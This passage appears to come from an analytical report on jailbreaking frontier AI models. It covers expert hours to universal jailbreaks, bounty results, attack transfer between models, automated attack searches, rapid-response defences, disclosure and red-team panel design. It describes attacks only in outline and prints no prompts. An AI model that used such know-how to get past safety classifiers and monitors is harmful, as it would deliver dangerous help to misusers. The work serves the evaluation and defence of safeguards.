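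Across all four programmes, participants found 21 high-risk weaknesses in about 1.7 million queries, or one in every 80,000. Participants in the Gray Swan competition succeeded once in every 31 attempts, though the tasks and standards were very different. Twenty-one successes against four different safeguards are too few to compare individuals, so the best data on how concentrated success is among participants come from easier targets, which yield thousands of successes.

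The bounty results also depend on who chooses to take part, since outside specialists beat both the two-stage system and safeguards very similar to Fable 5's using methods that bounty participants had missed.

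## How long expert testers need to find a jailbreak

AISI's specialists took more than seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for one well-protected model and six hours for another. Those times are short for safeguards meant to stop determined people, but an earlier system had lasted only ten minutes. Such tests give the most direct evidence of what highly skilled attackers can do, because the testers work to a stated standard and someone records their times.

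Expert-hours to a jailbreak are the hours skilled testers work to find a jailbreak that meets a fixed standard. This measures effort directly and is mostly unaffected by willingness to publish, since testers report their finds to the developer whether or not the public hears of them. The result depends on both the testers' skill and the strength of the safeguards, so a longer time is evidence of a stronger safeguard only if the testers are about as skilled as before.

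### What the clock covers

AISI's testers pose as attackers, with the developer's agreement, and try to extract answers that break the company's policies. AISI counts a jailbreak as strong only if those answers are about as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. It measures the time until an expert finds an attack that gets the model to comply with a high share of the harmful requests. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, compliance may be a poor measure of risk, because a compliant answer can still be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

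The hours don't include what the testers had already learned and built. Davies, whose team does this work, had been attacking models from most of the leading developers for two years when he described the results in December 2025. It is also unclear how many people shared the work, so six hours could mean six person-hours for one tester or 24 for a team of four. Davies called the time taken "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

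### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known result comes from two unnamed systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. AISI attacked both with requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. On the first system, an expert needed about ten minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. On the second, AISI had to develop a new universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of protection, including better refusal training and real-time monitoring, and to companies fixing universal jailbreaks faster.

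The two times measure different kinds of work. The ten minutes cover only finding and applying an attack that somebody else had already invented. If the first developer had blocked that attack, AISI might have needed an hour to invent another, or as long as it needed on the second system. Some of the 40-fold rise may come from blocking a single public attack. That still helps a defender, because people who cannot invent attacks depend on public ones.

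Luck alone is unlikely to explain the rise. If testers found jailbreaks at a constant average rate, as in the rate model, and the two systems were equally hard to break, the chance that the second would take at least 40 times as long as the first would be 1/(1 + 40), or about 2.4 per cent.

The seven hours are much less informative about the strength of the second system. Under the same assumption, one success after seven hours is consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with an average time anywhere from about 1.9 to 276 hours. If the true average were 276 hours, testers would still succeed within seven hours 2.5 per cent of the time. A second team of equal skill might have succeeded within a few hours or still been trying weeks later.

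### Which safeguards last longest

The time also depends heavily on what the tester asks for and whose model it is.

| Comparison | Longer time | Shorter time |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different kinds of harm | About 5 hours for biological misuse | About 10 minutes for other harms |
| Recent models from different developers, biological misuse | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | More than 7 hours | About 10 minutes |

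Developers often build a classifier guard for one category of harm and rely on refusal training for the others. AISI adds that a subject with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because blocking it inconveniences fewer people. Safeguards can have gaps even within a well-defended subject, and some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much easier to break. Users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor, and the developer cannot patch copies it no longer controls. The written summary of Davies's talk describes them as 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. If the comparison was with a model that takes five hours to break, an open-weight model would take about 20 minutes. AISI found that open-weight models took about as long to break as the less well-defended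 closed ones, so keeping a model closed does not by itself make it hard to break.

One possible remedy is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker who removes the model's refusals gains less. AISI later tested this on open-weight protein models and found the filtering effective and selective, though it may not survive further training by a user.

AISI also looked at whether more capable models are harder to attack. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with attack success rates from the earlier of the two Gray Swan competitions. More capable models were a little harder to attack on average, but GPQA scores accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

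That correlation is weak evidence. If it covered all 22 models in the competition, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.13 to 0.65, which is consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. The competition also tested AI agents and measured success rates, so it does not show how capability affects the hours an expert needs.

The times in the table support AISI's conclusion better. Testers needed five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but ten minutes to jailbreak it for other harms. The model's general capability was the same in both tests, so the difference must have come mostly from which harms its developer chose to protect against. AISI also points out that greater capability can help an attacker, for example when the main model can decode text that a weaker monitoring model cannot.

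### Six hours for GPT-5.5, and "within hours" for GPT-5.6

The later times come mainly from developers' system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks, because AISI's blog lists no second edition of the trends report. These cards mostly cover misuse for hacking, while the 2025 comparison covered biology.

OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.5 system card that AISI had developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check the final ones because the version it received had a configuration error. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards, and no comparable figure exists for the ones users received.

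AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, the family of models led by Sol, often within hours. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Even after OpenAI's fixes, AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

These jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, judging by its scores on public tests. AISI's attackers apparently avoided the loss of accuracy that came with the two attacks on Claude Opus 4.

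| System | Subject | Time AISI's testers needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system | Biology | About 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, from a public attack |
| Unnamed system, six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours | New universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5 | Hacking | A few hours, then about two more days | Individual answers, then some multi-step tasks, but not reliably |
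| GPT-5.6 | Hacking | Often "within hours" | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

The evidence in the table is too thin to conclude that safeguards improved quickly and then stalled, even though the times seem to follow that pattern. The subject changed from biology to hacking, the testers may have had different access, and "within hours" could mean two hours or twenty. Fable 5 took the longest to jailbreak, but that result comes from Anthropic, and the tasks may not have matched OpenAI's.

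The attackers have also improved. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks, and he expected this to continue. If safeguards became four times as hard to break while testers became four times as fast, the recorded time would stay the same. Timing today's testers on a system from 2025, with its original safeguards, would help separate the two trends. So would asking a new team to attack a current system without the methods AISI has built up.

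Automation makes the hours even harder to compare. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert might record only the one hour spent setting up such a program, even if it then runs overnight for twelve. A useful record of these attacks would include both the expert's time and the cost of computing.

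Hours from bounty programmes are not comparable with AISI's either. Anthropic's 1,000 hours of public testing before the Fable 5 launch are a total across many people, who found no universal jailbreak, whereas AISI's six hours ended in a successful jailbreak.

### What the testers had that attackers lack

OpenAI's main reply to the GPT-5.6 findings is that AISI had help no real attacker would get. OpenAI gave the testers the exact wording of its policies, let them read the reasoning of the model that judged each conversation, and told them immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary user whose request fails sees only a refusal or an interrupted answer, and has to guess which layer of defence stopped it.

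This is a good reason to expect outsiders to take longer. A tester who can see that an attempt nearly succeeded will keep refining it, while an outsider might abandon the same approach. But neither OpenAI nor AISI has published a time for the same task with ordinary access, so we don't know how large the advantage is. If outsiders needed ten times as long, six hours would become 60, or about a week and a half of full-time work.

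Privileged access mainly helps testers find attacks faster. An attack that works on a system set up like the public one should also work for someone without that access, so the hours measure how long it takes to find an attack, not to reuse it.

OpenAI also says that its outside red teamers carry knowledge from one launch to the next, which it regards as an advantage of long-standing relationships. This does help them find flaws, but it makes the time they take to find a jailbreak harder to interpret, because part of the work of breaking GPT-5.6 may have happened during tests of earlier models. A newcomer would have to do that work first, whereas Pliny has been attacking OpenAI's models for years. AISI's times are therefore probably a better guide to people like him than to a first-time attacker.

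Testers have less time than outsiders because they have to finish before a launch date, often while testing other models, whereas an outsider can keep attacking for as long as the model stays available.

### Good scores on fixed tests

Developers also measure safeguards by running a fixed set of known attacks, which is easy to do and to repeat. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell by almost four fifths, from 41 to 8.5 per cent. This is progress against those attacks, but it can't be used to calculate how many hours an expert would need to find a jailbreak, because an expert whose first attack fails will try something else.

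In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using both automated search and human red teamers, the success rate rose above 90 per cent for most of them. The human red teamers, recruited through a competition with prizes, got past every defence they attacked.

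Most of the original evaluations had therefore measured resistance to old attacks and revealed little about new ones. The study reports success rates, not how many hours an expert would need to break a defence. A defence that fails against 90 per cent of adaptive attacks may still be worth having as one layer among several. But the study gives a strong reason to distrust a near-zero attack success rate when nobody has tried to design an attack specifically for that defence.

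More recently, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With the safeguards set not to block anything, the best jailbreak from this search let the model complete 83.0 per cent of tasks on a hacking test, almost the same as the 83.6 per cent it completed without a jailbreak. With blocking switched on, the model completed 10 per cent of the tasks, and after OpenAI added more defences it completed none.

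AISI's testers nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every round. Some of those rounds may have come before the final repairs, so the automated search's zero and the testers' successes may describe different versions of the safeguards. Still, AISI did not expect its experts to stop succeeding just because the safeguards had blocked the best attack from an enormous automated search. GPT-5.5's card has a similar limitation. OpenAI says that the final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak its outside testers had found and verified, which shows only that the repairs worked on known attacks.

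### Seven hours against someone with weeks

Seven hours is hardly any protection against an attacker who is as skilled as AISI's testers and has a month to spare. Most people who might misuse a model are less skilled, so how well it is protected depends on how much longer they would take, which AISI did not estimate.

The rate model's results depend heavily on that missing number. Suppose an expert needs seven hours on average and an attacker works 40 hours a week for four weeks.

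| Attacker's speed | Average time to a jailbreak | Chance of success in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the expert | 7 hours | Nearly 100% |
| 10 times slower | 70 hours | 90% |
| 100 times slower | 700 hours | 20% |
| 1,000 times slower | 7,000 hours | 2% |

Someone ten times slower than a government specialist would probably still succeed within the month. Someone 100 times slower probably would not, but if 20 such people worked separately, there would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. A safeguard that nearly every individual would fail to break can therefore still be broken quickly when many people try.

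These chances are probably too high for the slower attackers. The seven-hour jailbreak was an invention, and some people could work through known techniques for years without inventing anything. The threshold model fits them better, and extra weeks would make little difference. The figures also assume that the developer never notices the attacker.

Account bans could matter more than the number of hours a jailbreak takes. Suppose the developer bans an attacker after ten hours of attempts on average, and that bans and successes both occur at random at constant rates. An expert who averages seven hours to a jailbreak would find one before being banned 59 per cent of the time, since (1/7) / (1/7 + 1/10) = 0.59. An attacker ten times slower would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time and would need about eight accounts on average. If new accounts are difficult to open, bans would be a much more serious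 obstacle to the slower attacker than to the expert. AISI's published times do not account for bans, so they may understate the protection a closed model gives against ordinary attackers.

AISI argues that strong safeguards can delay the point at which dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available, giving society time to prepare, though it does not claim they can stop all misuse. Adding seven hours to one expert's task does not create such a delay. Safeguards would have to hold back the much larger number of people who cannot do what the expert did, and the delay would last only until those people had an easier route to the same help.

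AISI found that some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took experts many hours. Someone who wants dangerous help and does not care which model provides it can often skip a model that takes seven hours to jailbreak and attack a similarly capable one that takes 30 minutes.

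## How one person's jailbreak reaches people without skill

Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, people who couldn't have found it themselves can copy it. The number of people who can get past a safeguard then depends less on how rare the skill is than on how many models the jailbreak works on and how long it keeps working. In the Gray Swan competition, where participants attacked AI agents, the attacks that beat the most robust model also worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. Developers can usually block a jailbreak once they know about it, but some published ones have kept working for months.

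### Only the first attacker needs skill

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, made this argument about ordinary hacking in the 1990s. *Strong Cryptography Can't Protect a Weak System* (Coffee, 1998) reports his view that an unusual attack is hard only for the first person to use it, because everyone afterwards runs that person's script. He compared these later attackers to a 15-year-old street criminal, who can fire a pistol without knowing any ballistics. He complained that the hackers people called teenage geniuses were mostly running somebody else's script against old flaws that administrators had not bothered to fix.

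Bruce Schneier described class breaks, flaws that expose every system of the same type at once, in *Class Breaks*, a 2017 essay on his blog Schneier on Security. A burglar who picks mechanical locks has to start again at every door, but someone who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can make one card that opens all of them. That person can also publish the software so that strangers can do the same.

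A universal jailbreak is close to a class break, because anyone who has it can get nearly every forbidden answer in a domain, whereas copying a narrow jailbreak gives other people only the answer its finder already got.

The comparison with hacking scripts fits repairs less well. In 1998 every administrator had to install a fix separately, so old scripts kept working on unpatched computers. A company that runs its own model can change the safeguards for all its users on the same day. The comparison fits open-weight models much better, since nobody can patch the copies already released.

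Copying a jailbreak also gives the user only some of the skills an attacker needs. A novice who asks about nerve agents still has to carry out the instructions and notice when they are wrong. In hacking, the model can do more of the work itself. Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that AI is letting people do things they don't know how to do themselves, because current models can break into networks with little direction. He adds that all of these models still do better when skilled people use them.

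### From a discovery to a working copy

Discovering a jailbreak takes the most skill, and a developer can prevent its spread altogether by fixing the weakness before anyone posts it. That requires the finder to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, and that AI needs the kind of disclosure system that cybersecurity built decades ago. A finder who does not know whom to tell, or who fears the company's reaction, may post the jailbreak or keep it private.

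Publishing a jailbreak takes willingness rather than skill, and people who publish can choose how much to reveal. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 of the Gray Swan competition's successful attacks on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, after checking that none worked on any closed model they tested. They described the most widely effective attacks only in outline. AI companies received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and only the British and American government institutes received everything.

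Using someone else's jailbreak can be as easy as pasting a block of text and adding a question. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reports that a single fixed attack can work across many requests, which lets people with little skill get harmful answers in bulk. In May 2024, Pliny released a version of ChatGPT with a jailbreak already built in, so users didn't have to paste anything.

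Some jailbreaks are harder to copy because they adapt to the model's replies and have no fixed text. Most of the automated attacks that got past Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were of this kind. Someone copying such an attack gets a general approach but still has to decide what to write next. A strong safeguard may therefore slow the spread of a jailbreak even after it is published, unless somebody turns the approach into software.

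Copiers are also easier to catch than inventors. Once a prompt is public, the developer can search for its text and close the accounts that send it. Copiers who reword the prompt well have a better chance of avoiding this, but doing so takes some skill.

### Attacks that beat the most robust model

A copied jailbreak is most useful if it works on many models. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by rerunning 2,679 of the competition's successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, on all 13 models from the competition and two others. The attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.5 per cent) and most often against Qwen3 VL (53 per cent).

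The success rates depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten.

| Model the attack originally beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when rerun | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

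Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting some basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. Simpler tricks can work on vulnerable models, but the stronger models have learned to resist them.

If this is right, the hardest attacks to find are also the most useful to copy. A successful attack on Opus 4.5 took about 17 times as many attempts as one on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but anyone who copied it could expect it to work about half the time or better on nearly any other model in the competition. A developer's exposure to copied attacks would then depend largely on the few people who can break the strongest model, even if they never attack that developer's models.

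Dziemian and colleagues do not report how many participants wrote the 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5, or how long they worked, so the results do not show that those participants were unusually skilled. Someone with ordinary skill and great patience could have written several of the attacks.

The difference between strong and weak sources may also be smaller than it looks. Opus 4.5 was broken in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was broken in all of them. If those 13 were the easiest scenarios, attacks written for them would do well on every model simply because the scenarios were easy. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would show whether the attacks or the scenarios explain the difference. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make transfer look more common than it is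 among attacks written for a single target.

The sample is small too. A 44 per cent success rate in 44 attacks has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 30 to 58 per cent. If several of the attacks used the same template, the true uncertainty is larger. Even so, the gap between 44 per cent and zero is probably too wide to be due to chance in which attacks were sampled.

All of these attacks were prompt injections, and jailbreaks may transfer differently. A typical attack tried to make the agent mark an important email as read, which would be fine in other circumstances. A jailbreaker asks for something the model should never provide, and may also have to get past a classifier built to block that subject. Jailbreaks that get past such a classifier might transfer less well. For example, if a jailbreak uses heavily disguised language, a less capable model may not understand it and may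 give a useless answer.

Many of the attacks were also unreliable. Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the models those attacks had originally beaten. Reruns did comparatively well on the Claude and GPT models, but even there as many as half failed. Somebody who has copied a jailbreak with a 50 per cent chance of working can try again, and has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries, but an attacker who has hidden instructions in an email may get only one chance.

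### How long a published jailbreak keeps working

Published jailbreaks have lasted anywhere from hours to most of a year. OpenAI took down Pliny's jailbroken version of ChatGPT within hours, while one of the most effective prompts that Shen and colleagues collected had been online for more than 240 days. Anthropic had a classifier against Amazon's technique ready within 18 days of the export controls, but its model was switched off, which gave it an exceptional reason to hurry. These cases are too different to establish a typical repair time.

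New models also block some old attacks. Gemini 3 Pro was not in the Gray Swan competition, so no participant had written an attack for it. Sixteen per cent of the collected attacks worked on it, compared with 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had apparently blocked a large share of the known attacks in one generation, but about 430 still worked.

Developers can also use a few examples of a jailbreak to block others like it. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024) on three models, including GPT-4o. They gave each defence one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests, and the defence learned from them.

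The best defence was a classifier guard further trained on the imitations. It cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15, while refusing only slightly more harmless requests than before. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. The average success rate across new and altered attacks was 12 per cent when the guard was trained on the original examples alone and about 1.3 per cent with the full set of imitations.

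A defence that had learned to recognise specific patterns of text blocked repeats of the known attacks nearly as quickly, but did much worse on altered versions. This matters because, according to Pliny, a small change of wording usually gets a blocked prompt working again. Even with the best defence, altered attacks kept about 6 per cent of their original success rate, compared with about 0.4 per cent for unaltered ones. People who paste a published prompt are therefore much easier to stop than people who know how to change it.

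A 1.3 per cent success rate is also less reassuring when somebody keeps trying. If each attempt had that chance independently, 50 attempts would produce at least one success 48 per cent of the time. This calculation ignores account bans, and one success on one request is far from a universal jailbreak, but developers still need monitoring as well as a quick repair.

The experiment measured how well the repaired defence worked, but not how long a company would take to notice a jailbreak, test the repair and release it. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could identify successful jailbreaks afterwards from the model's answers. They also wrote the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the repaired defence and look for a weakness in it. The 15-fold reduction therefore probably overstates how well the defence would work against skilled attackers.

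Peng and colleagues point out that rapid repair works best when one failure does little damage and an attacker needs the model over a long period. Someone developing a chemical weapon would probably need help for weeks, and a repair might cut off that help partway through. But with a universal jailbreak, the same person could ask every question they could think of on the first afternoon and save the answers. The repair would then only prevent them from asking for help when something went wrong. Repair is also less useful against a hacker who needs only one answer.

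An anonymous commenter on Schneier's 2026 essay pointed out that a defence against one person running a copied script also stops everyone else running it. A fix can therefore stop thousands of attackers at once if they all depend on the same discovery. It does little to stop the person who made the discovery, who may need only a few hours to make another.

### The technique Pliny withheld

Pliny usually posts his jailbreaks, but in July 2026 he said he had a technique that worked on all the major models and was keeping it private so he could disclose it to developers. It is unclear whether the developers received enough detail to reproduce it, or whether any fixed the weakness. Outsiders cannot check the unpublished technique, so his record is the main reason to take the claim seriously.

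The transfer results make the claim more plausible, because a single attack can work on models from many developers. This also makes private disclosure difficult. If Pliny told one company, its fix would protect only its own users. If he told all of them, he could not safely publish until the slowest had fixed the problem, and each additional person who knew about the technique could leak it.

Withholding a jailbreak only delays its spread, because somebody else may find the same one. As an invented example, suppose ten other people each have a 5 per cent chance of finding it in any month. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 40 per cent in the first month and 95 per cent within six months. The evidence on how often people rediscover attacks is mixed. In the Gray Swan competition, nine people converged on one reusable attack, but only one person found the most widely effective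 one. If that person had kept quiet, the other participants might not have found it for a long time.

Delaying publication of a jailbreak helps developers only if they use the time to fix the weakness. If they do nothing, the delay protects the public from copiers for a while, but anyone who has found the weakness and kept quiet can still exploit it. Publication puts pressure on a slow company, but it also gives the jailbreak to everyone.

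### Software as a substitute for skill

People without skill can copy a jailbreak that someone else discovered, and automation can let them find new ones. On weakly protected models, simple automation can be enough. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a random search.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that would cost an attacker less than about $14,000. Costs for the four models tested differed by more than a hundredfold, so if $14,000 is the top of that range, the cheapest jailbreak cost less than about $140. An unskilled person with a modest budget could therefore jailbreak the weakest model without an expert, but FAR.AI has not shown that money alone would be enough for the strongest two.

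These are costs to the first attacker. If somebody paid $14,000 to find a jailbreak and 1,000 people copied it, the cost would average $14 per user, though the copiers would pay almost nothing. A high price is a much stronger deterrent to a person who wants to misuse a model once than to a company, a government or a hobbyist willing to share the result.

Skilled people also get more out of automation, as Pliny did with his AI agents and AISI did with Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Once an expert has built such software, it can replace much of an expert's time. If AISI's program became public, its users would need far less skill than its inventors did, but they would still have to pay for computing and avoid bans.

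Better AI models might make automated attacks only modestly more effective, according to some indirect evidence from Peng and colleagues. They varied the model that wrote the imitation jailbreaks for training defences, from one with 8 billion parameters to one with 405 billion. Moving from the weakest model to the strongest cut the attack success rate against the best defence by about 40 per cent, though not steadily, and the rates for most of the other defences barely changed. Writing more imitations helped much more. Attackers have a different task, however, because their jailbreaks have to beat a defence instead of training one. Planning a long conversation may also depend more on the model's ability than imitating an example does.

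### Repairs and good intentions

A sceptic could still doubt that published jailbreaks do much harm, because developers repair them and the people who post them mostly want recognition or safer models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support part of this objection when they say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Companies can learn of a jailbreak when it is published, so a public jailbreak may be less dangerous than the same one kept private.

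If 1,000 people use a published jailbreak for one day before the developer blocks it, and one of them is dangerous, the public faces one day of use by a dangerous person. If that person instead found the jailbreak alone and used it unnoticed for a year, the public would face 365 days of such use, which is far worse. But very few dangerous people could find the jailbreak alone, and publication gives it to the rest. If the developer takes 240 days to block the published jailbreak instead of one, each dangerous user has it for about two-thirds as long as in the private case, and it reaches many more of them.

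People who copy a jailbreak don't necessarily share the good intentions of the person who found it. Schneier argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long training that teaches people these skills also gives them a moral code. A commenter on his essay offered another explanation, that years of study put off people with poor self-control and give teachers a chance to fail the dangerous ones. Under either explanation, copying is worrying because the people who do it have skipped the training.

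The jailbreakers whose motives are known are mostly those who chose to be visible, so their good intentions are also a poor guide to jailbreaks that nobody publishes. Government testers report their universal jailbreaks to developers without posting them. Someone who wants to misuse a model also has good reason to keep a jailbreak secret, because one user sending a few requests is harder to notice than a crowd sending the same text.

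There is much less evidence that copied jailbreaks have caused serious harm than that copying works. Shen and colleagues showed that shared prompts could be effective, but a prompt can be shared without anyone using it to cause harm. FAR.AI's warning about DeepSeek-V4-Pro likewise concerns what people with little skill could do. Even if cases of harm were common, they would be hard to document, because only the developer of a closed model can read its usage records, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no such records.

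FAR.AI points out in *Security Stress Test* that repairs don't solve the problem for open-weight models, on which a shared jailbreak can keep working indefinitely. Schneier expects people to pass around models without guardrails, much as earlier hackers passed around scripts. He also claims that small open models, especially in groups, are as good as the leading closed ones, but he gives no test results. As open models improve, dangerous people have less need for jailbreaks of closed ones.

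## What this means for designing and testing safeguards

A developer can cut the average attack success rate by nine-tenths without slowing the best attacker at all. Developers therefore need to report each tester's results separately, and to put more weight on testers' track records than on how many they recruit. No developer has shown that safeguards can stop the very best attackers, so it is harder to say whether developers should try to build ones that do.

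### How an average hides the best attacker

Suppose 100 people each make 100 attempts to get past a safeguard. Ninety-nine of them succeed ten times each, and one expert succeeds every time. The developer then improves the safeguard so that the 99 never succeed, but the expert's method still works.

| | Old safeguard | New safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| Median attacker's success rate | 10% | 0% |
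| Best attacker's success rate | 100% | 100% |

The improvement is real because 99 people can no longer get forbidden answers, but all 99 can get them again if the expert posts the method.

The average can also fall even when the safeguard has not changed. If another 900 people each make 100 attempts and every attempt fails, the new safeguard's rate drops from 1.0 to 0.1 per cent. An expert who succeeds on the third attempt and stops adds only three attempts to the total, while a persistent beginner can add thousands of failures.

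Listing every tester's best result and hours worked, including those of testers who failed, would avoid both problems. Suppose a developer gives five experts 40 hours each, and two of them find a universal jailbreak, after 6 and 15 hours. The average of those two times is 10.5 hours, but the five experts worked 141 hours in total, or about 70 hours per jailbreak. If they are equally skilled and find jailbreaks at a constant rate, 70 hours is the better estimate. If their skills differ a lot, neither average is very useful, and the developer should publish all five times.

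The two averages were far apart in Anthropic's public demonstration of February 2025. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four entrants who passed all eight levels took at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. All participants together spent about 3,700 hours, or 925 for each entrant who passed all eight. Fifty hours is a fair estimate of the time someone capable of finishing would need, while 925 is closer to the total time volunteers spend for each such person found. The 339 people who passed the first level averaged at most 11 hours each, so persistence probably explains part of the four entrants' success.

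Developers should also report the share of harmful tasks that each attacker fully completed. Even after answering seven of the eight questions, the entrants needed at least three more hours of active work to answer the last one, so a novice could not have applied their methods immediately to a new question. The jailbroken answers were also less complete than an unprotected model's. Their average scores on the eight questions added up to about 69 per cent of that model's total. Anthropic notes that entrants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they might have got more detail if they had kept trying.

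Testers need to attack the whole product, because an expert will use any gap in it. In Anthropic's earlier invited programme, Sharma and colleagues traced an apparent universal jailbreak to a fault in the surrounding software, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Knight, Kritz and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should test whole systems against clear product rules, using attacks that real people might attempt.

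### How large a panel has to be

Let *q* be the share of people who can break a safeguard. As in the threshold model, *n* people picked at random include nobody capable with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one capable person, this probability has to be 0.05, so

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*)

When *q* is small, *n* is about 3/*q*.

| Share of people who are capable | Panel needed |
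|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 998 |
| One in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

The capable person also has to find a jailbreak before the test ends. If only half of capable people would manage that, the developer should use *q*/2 instead of *q* in the formula, and the panel needed when *q* is 1 per cent grows from 299 people to 598.

A randomly chosen panel of testers is very unlikely to include anyone with the rarest skills. Suppose 100,000 people attack a model after its release, and one person in 100,000 can break it. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the attackers can break the model, but the developer would need a panel of about 300,000 people to be 95 per cent sure of finding such a person before release.

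Selecting testers changes the formula only by replacing *q* with the share of recruits who are capable, but this can make an enormous difference. Suppose 1 per cent of applicants are capable, and the developer sets a qualifying challenge that 80 per cent of capable people pass and 2 per cent of the others pass. Among those who pass, the capable share is

0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 29 per cent

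Nine recruits are then enough, but the developer still has to screen about 324 applicants to find nine who pass, slightly more people than the random panel needed. If the challenge takes two hours and the full test takes 40, the total work falls from about 12,000 hours to about 1,000.

Known experts have already passed a similar challenge by breaking earlier models. If a developer hires three people who each have a 70 per cent chance of breaking the safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3³, or 97 per cent, which is higher than with 299 random testers. This assumes that the three succeed or fail independently. If they all rely on the same techniques, the chance could be as low as 70 per cent, so a fourth expert with an unusual background may add more than a fourth who is famous. Clymer and colleagues would therefore add a bounty programme to bring in a wider range of people.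 They would also drop contractors who do much worse than the rest, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer and so might prefer the safeguard to pass.

Selection can also make a panel worse than a random one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that researchers who want to join OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks must be accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement and have their work judged by criteria they cannot see. People who jailbreak models for public recognition may well refuse. If these terms put off 80 per cent of capable people and 20 per cent of everyone else, the capable share drops from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent, and the panel has to grow from 299 to about 1,190 to have the same chance of including a capable person. The programmes may still be useful, as AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have suggested (*UK NCSC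 Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Infosecurity Magazine), but receiving few reports is weak evidence that few people could have written one.

Pay affects who applies, too. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which it calculated as $520 an hour for a skilled person who needs 50 hours. Someone with the average success rate of the public demonstration would need 925 hours and earn about $28 an hour. The offer therefore appeals much more to people who already know they are skilled, which helps the developer find them, but it may discourage talented beginners.

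### Which attackers a standard covers

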